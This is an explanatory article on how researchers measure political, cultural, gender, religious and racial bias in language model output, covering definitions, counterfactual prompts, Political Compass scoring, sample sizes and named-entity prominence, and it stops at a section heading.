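# Measuring political, cultural, gender, religious and racial bias in language model output

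## What bias in model output means and how it becomes a number

Bias in language model output is a systematic and unjustified difference in how the text treats people, groups or points of view. A language model is software trained on very large amounts of human writing to continue a piece of text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. People use these systems to summarise the news, draft references, write stories and ask about politics, so a slant that would matter little in one person's writing can repeat across millions of documents. Researchers look for bias by generating many outputs and counting whose names appear, which words stand near them, which themes come up and whose arguments are included.

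### A difference, and whether it is justified

Software can establish that a difference is "systematic", meaning that it recurs across many outputs more often than chance would produce. But a person has to argue that the difference is "unjustified", meaning that there is no good reason for it.

In *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), the international standards bodies ISO and IEC define bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" between people, groups or objects. Such a difference can be counted, and whether it is fair is a separate question. A university that mostly hires people with relevant qualifications is biased by this definition but can still be fair. A policy of rejecting every applicant is unbiased, but qualified applicants would call it unfair.

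This neutral sense is also the older one. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) traces the word to a French term for a slant, which entered English through the game of bowls, which uses lopsided balls. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, as summarised in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, covers both senses by defining bias as a systematic departure from a standard. The word becomes a criticism when the standard is a genuine norm, such as a referee's impartiality. Most people who are told that a model has a religious bias will take it as a criticism, so researchers who have shown only a difference should describe it as a difference.

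Some differences in how a model treats groups are correct. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) includes test questions, based on American law, whose correct answers depend on the group. A shop that bans headwear may refuse a job applicant's baseball cap but must accommodate a hijab. A synagogue hiring an executive director may consider only Reform Jews. The paper also reviews 37 existing fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Of these, 32 are based on the assumption that groups should be treated the same, so a model that ignored group membership could score perfectly on most of the 37.

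A model may accurately reproduce a historically common association and still do harm, as *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out. The paper objects to who bears a racial disparity, as well as to the statistical difference, because the disparity falls on people whom a particular history has denied equal standing. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) similarly defines social bias as arising from historical and structural inequalities of power. This definition fits race and gender well but party politics less well, since two large parties may take turns in government and each may have a fair complaint about a chatbot.

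### Five kinds of bias

Political bias favours one party, ideology or side of a dispute. For example, a model summarising an article about a budget fight might give four sentences to the government's reasons and one to the opposition's. Real cases tend to be less obvious. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) examined news summaries by four models (Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT) and found them largely neutral, with slight leanings in some.

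Cultural bias means treating one culture's people, customs or works as the default. Wang and colleagues report, for example, that Gemini recommended the English actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China.

To illustrate gender bias, *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) reproduces two reference letters for 22-year-old students at the same university. The letter for Kelly, a woman, focuses on her interpersonal skills and her "exceptional teamwork". The letter for Joseph, a man, describes "a natural leader and role model". Neither letter contains anything unkind, and a reader who saw only one of them would not notice any bias.

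The same survey includes a pair of stories that suggests racial bias. A prompt for a story about an Asian woman produced a story about Li Hua, who moves from China to the United States as a girl, studies hard and gets a job at a technology firm. The prompt hadn't mentioned China or emigration. A prompt for a story about a White man produced one about Jack, an ordinary man who saves up to see the world. But the two prompts differ in gender as well as race, so we can't tell from this pair which one caused the difference. Researchers prefer a counterfactual pair, which is two inputs that are identical except for one feature, such as a name, a religion or a political side. The letters for Kelly and Joseph come close, though a single pair could still differ by chance.

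Religious bias can appear in the biographies that models write for made-up people. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Christians and people without a religious affiliation were overrepresented in these biographies compared with the real population. It also reports a reason for caution about this result, which is that the models' training text also describes religion outside the United States.

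Research on the five kinds of bias is very uneven. Of the 189 papers that Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, 151 dealt with gender, 57 with race or ethnicity and 36 with religion. *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2023) counted 114 papers on gender bias and six on political bias. Over 90% of the papers in that survey focused on English.

### Portrayal and allocation

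Biased text can do two main kinds of harm, defined here as in *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020). A representational harm occurs when a system shows some social groups in a less favourable light than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. An allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs.

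Kelly's letter is a possible representational harm as soon as the model writes it. If a scholarship committee reads both letters and picks Joseph for his leadership, Kelly also suffers an allocational harm. Text analysis can detect only how the letters portray Kelly and Joseph. To show that the letters led to Kelly losing the scholarship, someone would have to study how the committee used them, or at least test them on people who make such decisions.

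Researchers often cite a harm without measuring it. Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software. Thirty cited allocational harm as a motivation, and four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many of the others studied stereotypes and pointed to a hypothetical later effect, typically in the screening of job applications. Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating bad portrayal as a harm in its own right, because people pass on beliefs about groups partly through language.

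The line between the two forms is not always clear. ISO/IEC list a system's worse performance for some groups separately, as unfair quality of service. The British government's guidance *LLM Bias* classifies one example, the higher error rate of speech recognition for Black speakers, as representational harm.

### What the tools pick out of a text

Between the raw text and any number stands a tool that extracts something countable. The main ones are easiest to understand on an example. Suppose a model writes this invented passage about a proposed limit on rents:

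> Senator Ruth Hale called the rent cap a lifeline for families. Landlords warned that it would cost Denver 4,000 new homes.

| Method or term | What it identifies | In this passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named entity recognition (NER) | Names of people, places, organisations and similar items, with their type | Ruth Hale, a person; Denver, a place |
| Entity linking | The one person, place or organisation in a database that a name refers to | Denver the city, not John Denver the singer |
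| Sentiment | A positive, negative or neutral tone; target sentiment is the tone towards one named entity | Mixed overall, neutral towards Hale |
| Topic model | Themes that recur across many documents, without a list of themes in advance | Nothing from one passage; from hundreds, perhaps a group containing "rent", "landlords" and "homes" |
| Frame | The aspect of an issue that a text emphasises | Family hardship, then the supply of housing |
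| Stance | A position for or against a stated proposal | Hale for the cap, landlords against it, the passage itself neither |
| Perspective analysis | Which viewpoints a text presents, how fully, and whether as its own or as other people's | Two viewpoints, one sentence each, both other people's |

An entity's prominence is its share of all the entity mentions in a set of outputs. If this passage were the whole set, Hale and Denver would each have a prominence of one half. Specialised programs can do most of these jobs, but researchers can also use a grader model, a second language model that scores the first one's output against written criteria. The criterion here might be "Does the text give a reason against the cap? Answer 0 or 1."

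Perspective analysis is unrelated to Perspective API, a free tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates a short text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, roughly the kind of rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) counts 241 papers that use or study the tool. It will go out of service after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

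### From a prompt to a judgement

Every measurement follows the same chain: prompt, output, extracted feature, score, baseline, judgement. A small invented case shows all six links.

Suppose a researcher prompts a model a hundred times for a short story about a nurse. Named-entity recognition (NER) finds the main character's name in each story, and a list of first names gives the character's likely gender, which is the extracted feature. If the list classes 92 characters as women and 8 as men, the score is the share of women, 0.92.

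The researcher then compares the score with a baseline. If the baseline is an equal split between women and men, the gap is 0.92 − 0.50 = 0.42. If it is the share of women among real nurses, say 0.88, the gap is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04, which a hundred stories could easily produce by chance. Choosing between these baselines means deciding whether fiction ought to mirror the workforce, and the answer may differ between a realistic novel and a careers leaflet for schools. For an account of the staff of an actual hospital, the researcher would use the factual record instead.

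Errors can also arise before the score is compared with a baseline. For example, a name list that treats every Andrea as a woman will miscount Italian men with that name. This reduces the score's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure, even if the score is reported to two decimal places.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a framework from the social sciences that makes such problems easier to locate. It separates a broad idea, an explicit definition of that idea, the instruments that apply the definition and the resulting measurements. Their example is text that demeans social groups. The researcher first decides which groups to include, for instance women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then lists observable patterns, such as equating a group with animals, objects or a disease. Trained annotators count the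 patterns in each output, and the sum is the measurement. If a colleague objects that the list leaves out slurs, the problem is in the definition, and more careful counting won't fix it. In the nurse example, the misread Andreas are a fault of the instrument, while a complaint that the gender of fictional nurses is a poor sign of sexism concerns the definition. Wallach and colleagues want to keep the argument about definitions separate largely because people who know nothing about software can join it.

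An early use of the chain on a large model dates from 2020, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers used the co-occurrence method. They wrote prompts such as "She was very" and "The Black man was very", had the model continue each one 800 times, and counted which words occurred near the term for the group. "Beautiful" appeared 158 times in the outputs about women, compared with about 24 times for the average descriptive word. The researchers ran similar counts for six religious categories, including atheism. For race, they also scored the words using a dictionary that rates sentiment from −100 to 100, and the words near "Black" had the lowest sentiment in five of the seven model sizes tested.

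OpenAI's researchers warned that the prompts behind the racial result had forced the model to write about race, which it might seldom do unprompted. They also warned that a text about slavery contains many negative words whatever attitude it expresses, so word counts alone can't show whether a low score comes from a model that demeans Black people or from one that accurately describes what others did to them.

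### Harmful how, and to whom

Many published studies of bias report a score without explaining which system behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why. This is the main criticism Blodgett and colleagues make in their survey. They found that 16% of the papers gave only a vague motivation or none, and 32% showed no apparent ethical concern, often focusing on the system's performance instead.

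The term "racial bias" can cause confusion because it covers findings that put different people at risk. In one, software places names common among African Americans closer to unpleasant words than it places names common among European Americans. In another, a toxicity detector rates tweets as more offensive when they contain features of African-American English. The first finding concerns how a system represents the people it describes, and the second concerns how it treats the people who write, so a fix for one may do nothing for the other.

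Five years later, 155 of the 189 papers that Ghosh and Wilson read still had no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical one. Of those 155, 94 had come out in the preceding five years, so the advice had not become normal practice. That count doesn't show that habits got worse, because the field grew quickly in the same period.

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, doubt that definitions will be enough. They argue that the word "bias" always implies a standard, even when none is stated. The law can supply one when a bank uses software to decide on loans, but they argue that when a model writes an essay or a story, there is no such standard and no alternative output to compare. They would rather ask what position the text comes from. Their claim about alternative outputs seems too strong, since a researcher can create one by changing a name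 in the prompt, as with Kelly and Joseph. But they are right that comparing outputs doesn't supply a standard, and disputes over what a neutral answer would be are largely disputes about that standard.

For the nurse stories, a researcher could reply to Blodgett and colleagues that if a publisher uses the model to write picture books, boys who read them learn that nursing is for women, and that this is worth preventing even though most nurses are women. A critic might doubt that boys learn this, but a study of young readers could test it.

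## Choosing the prompts, the comparison and the sample size

Before counting anything, a researcher has to decide what to ask the model, what to change between requests, and how many responses to collect. The invented nurse example repeated one prompt a hundred times, which isn't enough to support a claim about the model because a slightly different prompt might have produced different stories.

### Ways to elicit text

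Researchers get text from a model in five main ways.

| Method | Example | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questionnaire | "The rich are too highly taxed": agree or disagree? | Which answers a model picks from a fixed set | What it writes when it is free to answer in its own words |
| Sentence completion | "Accountant is ..." | How probable each next word is | Whether the same association appears in longer texts |
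| Realistic writing request | "Write a blog about AI regulation" | The stance and content of text that people might really use | How often people make such a request |
| Counterfactual pair | The same story request for a daughter and for a son | The effect of the one feature that changed | Whether the effect is unjustified, or occurs in other requests |
| Logs of real use | Conversations that users have shared | What people ask and what they receive | The cause of a difference, since people who mention different groups often want different things |

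Many studies combine two of these. For example, a researcher can turn a request from a log into a counterfactual pair, which adds a controlled comparison to a realistic prompt.

### How questionnaire answers become coordinates

Most early work on political bias used questionnaires, and a popular one was the Political Compass Test, a public online quiz. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers give two scores between −10 and +10, one running from the economic left to the economic right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

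The website doesn't publish its weights. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) recovered them by submitting 372 sets of random answers and recording the coordinates returned. A linear formula fitted to 322 of the sets predicted the coordinates of the other 50 almost perfectly. Eighteen propositions affect only the economic coordinate, 43 affect only the social one, and one affects neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on an economic proposition moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, more than twice the 0.47 points that a social proposition moves the social coordinate.

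For either axis, the formula is

C = b + Σ p(q, a) × w(q, a)

where b is a constant, w(q, a) is the weight of answer a to proposition q, p(q, a) is the probability that the model gives that answer, and the sum runs over all propositions and answers. Suppose the four answers to an economic proposition have weights of 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6, and the model gives them with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%. The proposition then adds 0.06 + 0.04 − 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.12, a small step to the left.

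### Why the coordinates are fragile

Many models don't give valid answers to the Political Compass Test unless the prompt forces them to choose. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the test's propositions and four answer options without telling them to pick one. Four models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model failed to give one about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 presented arguments for both sides. Earlier researchers had mostly added an instruction to pick one option. Röttger and colleagues tried several such instructions, and one of the stronger ones said the user would lose their job if the model didn't comply. The resulting score measures which side a model picks when forced to choose, and may tell us little about what it would write in an essay.

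Small changes in wording can also change the results. When Röttger and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the propositions, its coordinates moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). That is further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's 2020 chart. Across ten such rewordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions.

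The order of the answer options can give a model a political score even if it ignores the questions. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores about (0, +4.36), which looks distinctly authoritarian. They therefore reversed the options and their labels in turn and averaged the results, which puts such a model at (0, 0). A score near the centre can then come from either a moderate model or one that ignores the questions, so they also checked individual answers. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, chose the left-libertarian side of a proposition half the time, the rate expected by chance. The largest Gemma model did so about 70% of the time.

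The questions themselves are also open to criticism. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, object that the test has little documentation and includes irrelevant items, such as one on whether astrology works. They compared it with political items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. For the left-wing statements and then for the right-wing ones, they subtracted the share of responses that disagreed from the share that agreed. Their final score is

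(right-wing result − left-wing result) / 2

which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, the left-wing result is 0.4. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, the right-wing result is −0.2, and the score is −0.3. Faulborn and colleagues also reversed every statement, so that a model that agrees with everything doesn't count as biased. They found that the Political Compass Test exaggerated the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5, although models trained to follow instructions still leaned left.

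*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a practical basis for large comparisons, citing earlier evidence that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. This seems right about the direction, since GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every rewording. But it doesn't show that the exact coordinates are reliable, and a claim that one model is a point further left than another needs much better evidence than a single run.

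### The same test in 300 versions

Debevc and colleagues, whose study came out in September 2026, measured how far each choice moves the score. They gave the test to eight open models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, in 14 languages. They varied eight things:

- the language
- the introductory context
- the wording of the instruction
- whether the question or the options came first
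- the style of the answer labels, such as letters or numbers
- the order of the options and labels
- the length of any persona, meaning an instruction to answer as, say, a Marxist
- the wording of that persona

Testing all 134,400 combinations would have cost too much, so the researchers sampled 300 for each model and persona, with each language appearing about 21 times. They repeated this at three levels of numerical precision because people often compress models to run them on cheaper hardware.

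Language was among the strongest influences, often shifting a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instruction and the style of the answer labels also had noticeable effects. Placing the options before the question mattered less than language, and compression mattered least. A shift of 0.8 points wouldn't move Gemma 3 12B, with its average economic coordinate of −2.73, across the centre, but it could easily move a model that starts near it. Without a persona, the larger models mostly landed in the left-libertarian quadrant.

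Letting a model explain itself before choosing may move the score further. In a small English-language comparison, models that reasoned at length first scored 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian than when they answered multiple choice directly. These figures are rough because only 12 prompt versions per model matched exactly. All eight models are fairly small, and the largest current systems may vary less.

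### Sentence completion against longer texts

Sentence-completion tests for gender bias, much like questionnaires for political bias, are inexpensive to run, easy to repeat and unlike most real use. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested whether they predict bias in longer texts. They took 40 occupations, half with mostly male workers and half with mostly female workers. In the short test, they gave each model the occupation followed by "is" and compared the probabilities of male next words, such as "he", and female ones, such as "she". For the longer texts, they asked for bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, profiles of imaginary product users, and short passages for people learning English. They generated at least 30 texts per occupation for each task and classified each text as male or female by its pronouns.

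They calculated three scores for both kinds of output and averaged each score over the occupations. "Neutrality" is the size of the gap between the male and female shares, so a higher score means a less neutral model. "Skew" is the male share minus the female share. "Stereotype" is the share that matches the occupation's majority gender minus the share that doesn't. If a model makes 90% of nurses women and 90% of carpenters men, its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.8, but its skew is 0 because the two occupations cancel out.

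Lum and colleagues then ranked seven models on the short test and on each longer task. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The nine correlations between the short test and the longer tasks ranged from −0.39 to 0.57, with an average of 0.12, and none was statistically significant. Rankings on one longer task hardly predicted rankings on another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18.

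With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so this study could have missed a moderate relationship. The models also came from just two families, Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM, both now old. Still, a publisher would need a positive reason to trust the short test when choosing a model for children's stories, and this study doesn't provide one.

### Changing one word in a realistic request

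*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) cites that result as a reason to measure bedtime stories directly. Each prompt specified a storyteller, the country the family came from and a listener, either a daughter or a son. The researchers requested five stories for every combination of 16 models, 35 countries, 12 storytellers and two listeners, for a total of 67,200. After removing refusals and failed outputs, they compared stories for daughters with stories for sons where the model, country and storyteller were the same.

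Words about agency, such as those for acting and achieving, appeared 32.14 times per 1,000 words in stories for daughters and 34.88 times in stories for sons. Words about communion, meaning warmth and closeness to others, appeared 49.33 times in stories for daughters and 46.00 times in stories for sons. Since only the listener changed, the researchers can attribute these differences to the listener's gender. But the differences are small. If each story were 150 words long, sons would hear one more agency word in every two or three stories, which a parent would be unlikely to notice. Researchers use the same design to swap names, or to ask for the arguments of opposing political sides.

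### Writing requests built from logs

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) used logs of real chatbot conversations to make controlled prompts that resemble what users write. They started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of conversations. After filtering out non-English and obviously irrelevant messages, they used GPT-4 to find 32,100 messages about political issues, including 8,700 requests for help with writing. Four annotators replaced the issue in each writing request with a blank and removed any phrase that favoured a side, but kept spelling mistakes such as "poeem". This produced 3,916 different templates.

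Röttger and colleagues also drew 212 issues from the political messages and wrote each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining the 3,916 templates with every version of every issue gives 3,916 × 212 × 3 = 2,490,576 prompts. For their experiments, they used 1,000 of the templates and collected five responses per prompt from each of eight models. A grader model labelled every response on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals.

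For every model, at least half of the responses to neutral prompts had the same label on more than 70% of the issues. For GPT-4o-mini, this was true of 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those the label was for or against rather than neutral. Some of these consistent positions are welcome, since 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy. Others are more contested. The researchers compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, using answers from volunteers on a political website, and found them closer to Democratic than Republican voters on 17. But on the death penalty, Democratic voters were almost evenly split, while the models mostly wrote against it.

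These results are averages over the prompt set and may differ from what users ordinarily see. Because every template is paired with every issue, a request for a chaotic rap about cryptocurrency regulation counts as much as a request for an essay on abortion. All the prompts are in English.

### American and Chinese issues in two languages

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) adapted the method to compare languages and countries. From 13,374 news articles, they selected 30 issues about the United States that appeared in Chinese news and 30 about China that appeared in American news. They combined these with 100 writing templates, three framings and two languages to make 36,000 prompts. Two American and two Chinese models each answered every prompt once, and a grader model labelled the stance of each response.

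The table below shows the share of responses in favour of an issue minus the share against it, in percentage points. A negative number means the model wrote against the issues more often than for them.

| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
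| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen 3 (China) | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

All four models wrote more favourably about China-related issues in Chinese than in English. On Xi Jinping's approach to governance, for example, GPT-4o-mini was mostly neutral in English and most often supportive in Chinese. Lim and Röttger compared the effects of language and the model's country of origin using a measure of how far two sets of labels differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. The average difference was 0.066 when the language changed and 0.056 when the country of origin changed. Language mattered somewhat more overall, although origin mattered more for many issues about the United States.

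Lim and Röttger conclude that English prompts favour the United States and Chinese prompts favour China. The US columns of the table fit this conclusion less well, because both American models wrote more favourably in Chinese. One likely reason is that a response can support an issue "about the United States" without supporting the United States. The list of issues includes cooperation between China and Russia against the US, and support for that would count as a positive response. The effect of a model's country of origin is also hard to explain, because models from the two countries differ in their training data and in much else.

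The language of a direct question also affects the answer. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues using five methods, including adding an opposing argument and translating the question. The stance stayed the same in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, and translation changed it more than any other method. They also report that the models almost always took a side, but some of the questions listed two countries as the possible answers, which probably encouraged this.

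### How many responses are enough

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model criticises a policy in 40% of its responses to one version of a prompt and 45% of its responses to another. The researcher accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. This second figure is the test's power. The number of independent responses needed per condition is

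n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.40 and p₂ = 0.45, this is about 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or 1,530 responses per condition. A difference of ten points would need only about a quarter as many.

Responses to the same prompt are rarely independent, however. If a template asks for a protest song, most of the responses will be critical, and the tenth will add little information to the first nine. The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures this similarity and is 0 for unrelated responses and 1 for identical ones. With m responses per prompt, the researcher has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, which raises the total to about 5,700 responses per condition, or ten responses to each of about 570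 prompts.

It is therefore usually better to write more prompts than to repeat the same ones. At this correlation, ten responses to one prompt give as much information as 2.7 independent responses, and even a thousand would give only as much as about 3.3. If the correlation were the same in IssueBench, its 5,000 responses per issue for each model would be equivalent to about 2,300 independent ones. Repetition is least useful when the researcher turns off the model's randomness, as Lim and Röttger did, because the model then gives nearly the same response each time. Using the same prompts in both conditions can reduce the number needed, because whatever makes a template attract criticism then affects both.

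### Correcting for many comparisons

Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and bias studies often run dozens of tests. If a model treats all groups alike and a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With one test for each of the 212 issues in IssueBench, the researcher should expect about 11 false alarms.

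One remedy is the Holm correction, which Muthukumarana and colleagues used. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference exists. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, checks that each is at or below its threshold, and stops at the first failure. With four tests, the thresholds are 0.05/4, 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05. Suppose the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200. The first two pass, but 0.030 is above 0.025, so the researcher reports two differences instead of the three that fall below 0.05. In the bedtime stories, the shift from communion towards agency in stories for sons remained significant after this correction in 14 of the 15 models with enough data.

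The Holm correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, so it can miss real differences when there are hundreds of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. Three of the four results above would pass it. This procedure may suit a first search for issues to examine more closely.

Neither correction shows that a difference is large enough to matter. Debevc and colleagues used 5,400 prompt configurations per model, and in seven of the eight models the p-values for language, option order and several other factors were at or below 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Chance can't explain those effects, but some moved the score by only a fraction of a point on a 20-point scale.

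## Extracting named entities and measuring who is mentioned

A chatbot that names one party's candidates three times as often as another's gives the first party's candidates more attention, even if it is polite about both. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, cite evidence that the visibility of parties and issues influences how people vote, whatever the tone of the coverage. Mentions are also easier to agree on than slant, since readers who disagree about whether an answer is fair to Kamala Harris will rarely disagree about whether it mentions her.

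### From names to counts

To measure who appears in a set of outputs, a researcher detects the names, merges different ways of referring to the same entity, links each entity to a database, counts, normalises the counts and compares them with a baseline. This invented passage shows how much the early steps matter:

> Senator Ruth Hale defended the rent cap. Hale said it would protect families, and she accused Mayor Luis Ortega of siding with landlords. The senator will debate Ortega in Denver.

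NER software labels each word as the start of a name, the continuation of a name, or neither. Here it should find five names: "Ruth Hale", "Hale", "Luis Ortega", "Ortega" and "Denver". A program that stopped at this point would report five entities with one mention each.

The next step merges "Hale" with "Ruth Hale" and "Ortega" with "Luis Ortega". Coreference resolution, which finds words that refer to the same thing, can also assign "she" and "the senator" to Hale. The table gives the resulting counts, with each entity's share in brackets.

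| What the researcher counts | Hale | Ortega | Denver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names, with variants merged | 2 (0.40) | 2 (0.40) | 1 (0.20) |
| Names, pronouns and descriptions | 4 (0.57) | 2 (0.29) | 1 (0.14) |
| Passages that mention the entity | 1 (0.33) | 1 (0.33) | 1 (0.33) |

Hale and Ortega are named equally often, but Hale has twice as many mentions when pronouns and descriptions also count. Either counting rule is defensible if the researcher applies it to everyone, but the software may not apply it evenly. For example, a tool that often failed to link a singular "they" to the person it refers to would undercount mentions of nonbinary people.

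Researchers who study political bias also match people to their parties during entity linking. Damião and colleagues had GPT-4o extract politicians and parties from answers about the 2024 European elections and assign each one to a national party, so a mention of Hildegard Bentele counted towards Germany's Christian Democratic Union. They told it to ignore official institutions such as the European Parliament, and checked all the European results by hand. In a sample of American results, they found no politicians assigned to the wrong party, but in about 3% of cases GPT-4o detected a politician, such as Virginia's then attorney general Jason Miyares, without assigning a party. If such gaps were more common for one party's lesser-known politicians, that party would seem to be mentioned less often than it was.

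### Counting mentions or counting responses

Suppose a model writes 100 summaries of an election between Hale and Ortega. Hale's name appears once in each of 60 summaries, and Ortega's appears four times in each of 20. Ortega has 80 of the 140 mentions, or 57%. But a voter who reads one summary at random is three times as likely to see Hale's name as Ortega's.

Counting every mention of a name is useful for studying emphasis within long texts. Counting the responses that contain the name shows how many readers would come across it, and is better suited to significance tests because ten mentions in one essay aren't ten independent observations. The choice makes little difference for headlines, since a headline seldom names anyone twice.

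Damião and colleagues counted each entity once per chatbot answer. For headlines collected from search engines, they counted each political family once per headline, so a headline naming Maximilian Krah, his party (the AfD) and its group in the European Parliament counted as one mention of the radical right. Otherwise, a headline that named both a politician and their party would have counted twice.

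A researcher can also count distinct names. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) examined the author names that three models invented when asked who wrote academic papers, and counted them in two ways. One count weighted each invented name by the number of papers it appeared on, which reflects what users would see. By this measure, Chinese names made up 17.3% of the invented names, close to their 16.2% share in a dataset of 1.9 million real papers. The other count included each invented name once, which reflects the variety of names a model can produce. The two counts can give opposite results. A model that put a single invented Korean name on 500 papers would seem to overrepresent Korean authors by the first count and underrepresent them by the second.

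### Prominence and what to compare it with

Raw counts depend on how much a model writes, so researchers usually convert them into shares. An entity's prominence is

P(e) = c(e) / Σ c(j)

where c(e) is the number of mentions of entity e and the sum runs over all the entities in the set. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, calculate it separately for each topic and each side of a debate.

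Suppose a model's headlines about rent control contain 1,000 entity mentions, of which 300 refer to Hale. Her prominence is 300 / 1,000 = 0.30. If her average prominence across a group of models is 0.15, her prominence in this model's headlines is twice the average.

Because the shares always add up to 1, an entity's prominence can fall even if the model mentions it just as often. If a second model also mentions Hale 300 times but names many other senators, for a total of 2,000 mentions, her prominence is only 0.15. It therefore helps to report the number of mentions per response as well.

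The average also includes the model being examined, which pulls the average towards that model's own score. With 11 models and an average of 0.15, the other ten average (11 × 0.15 − 0.30) / 10 = 0.135, so this model's score of 0.30 for Hale is about 2.2 times the average of the others.

More seriously, a cross-model average can't reveal a bias that all the models share. If every model gave Hale a prominence of 0.30, each would match the average exactly. An outside baseline avoids this problem. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) pooled stories by 19 models and compared the characters' names with civil registries. "Leo" accounted for 16.6% of the named characters in French, but only 0.7% of registered babies. The registry is an imperfect baseline because it covers births in 2020 and fictional characters can be any age, but that can hardly explain a 24-fold gap.

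### Adding a tone to each name

To measure target sentiment, researchers use a classifier that labels the attitude a sentence expresses towards a marked entity as positive, neutral or negative. For each entity, they then divide the number of mentions with each label by the total number of mentions. If 60 of Hale's 300 mentions are positive, 150 neutral and 90 negative, the shares are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30.

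Nadeem and colleagues summarise each entity by its most common label, which would make Hale "neutral". This rule ignores how common the other labels are, so an entity with shares of 0.05 positive, 0.50 neutral and 0.45 negative would also be neutral. Subtracting the negative share from the positive share distinguishes the two, giving −0.10 for Hale and −0.40 for the other entity.

Hoxha and Qirici (2026), in *From Entity Mentions to Tone*, use this subtraction to compare how news outlets treat public figures. They ran Google's Gemma 4 on 8,358 Albanian news articles. Researchers could apply the same pipeline to text written by models. But they asked the model for only one sentiment score per article and gave that score to everyone named in it. A prime minister who visited earthquake victims would get a negative score because of the earthquake.

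Their preferred prompt produced entities for only 40% of the articles. Few news articles contain no names, so most of the blanks were probably failures of the tool rather than true zeros.

The sentiment classifier may itself be biased for or against the people named. Hoxha and Qirici describe an experiment by Elbouanani and colleagues in which the labels for otherwise identical phrases changed when the researchers replaced one politician's name with another's. Using made-up names reduced the problem, so a researcher can substitute them for the real names before scoring the tone and restore the real names afterwards.

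### Headlines from eleven models

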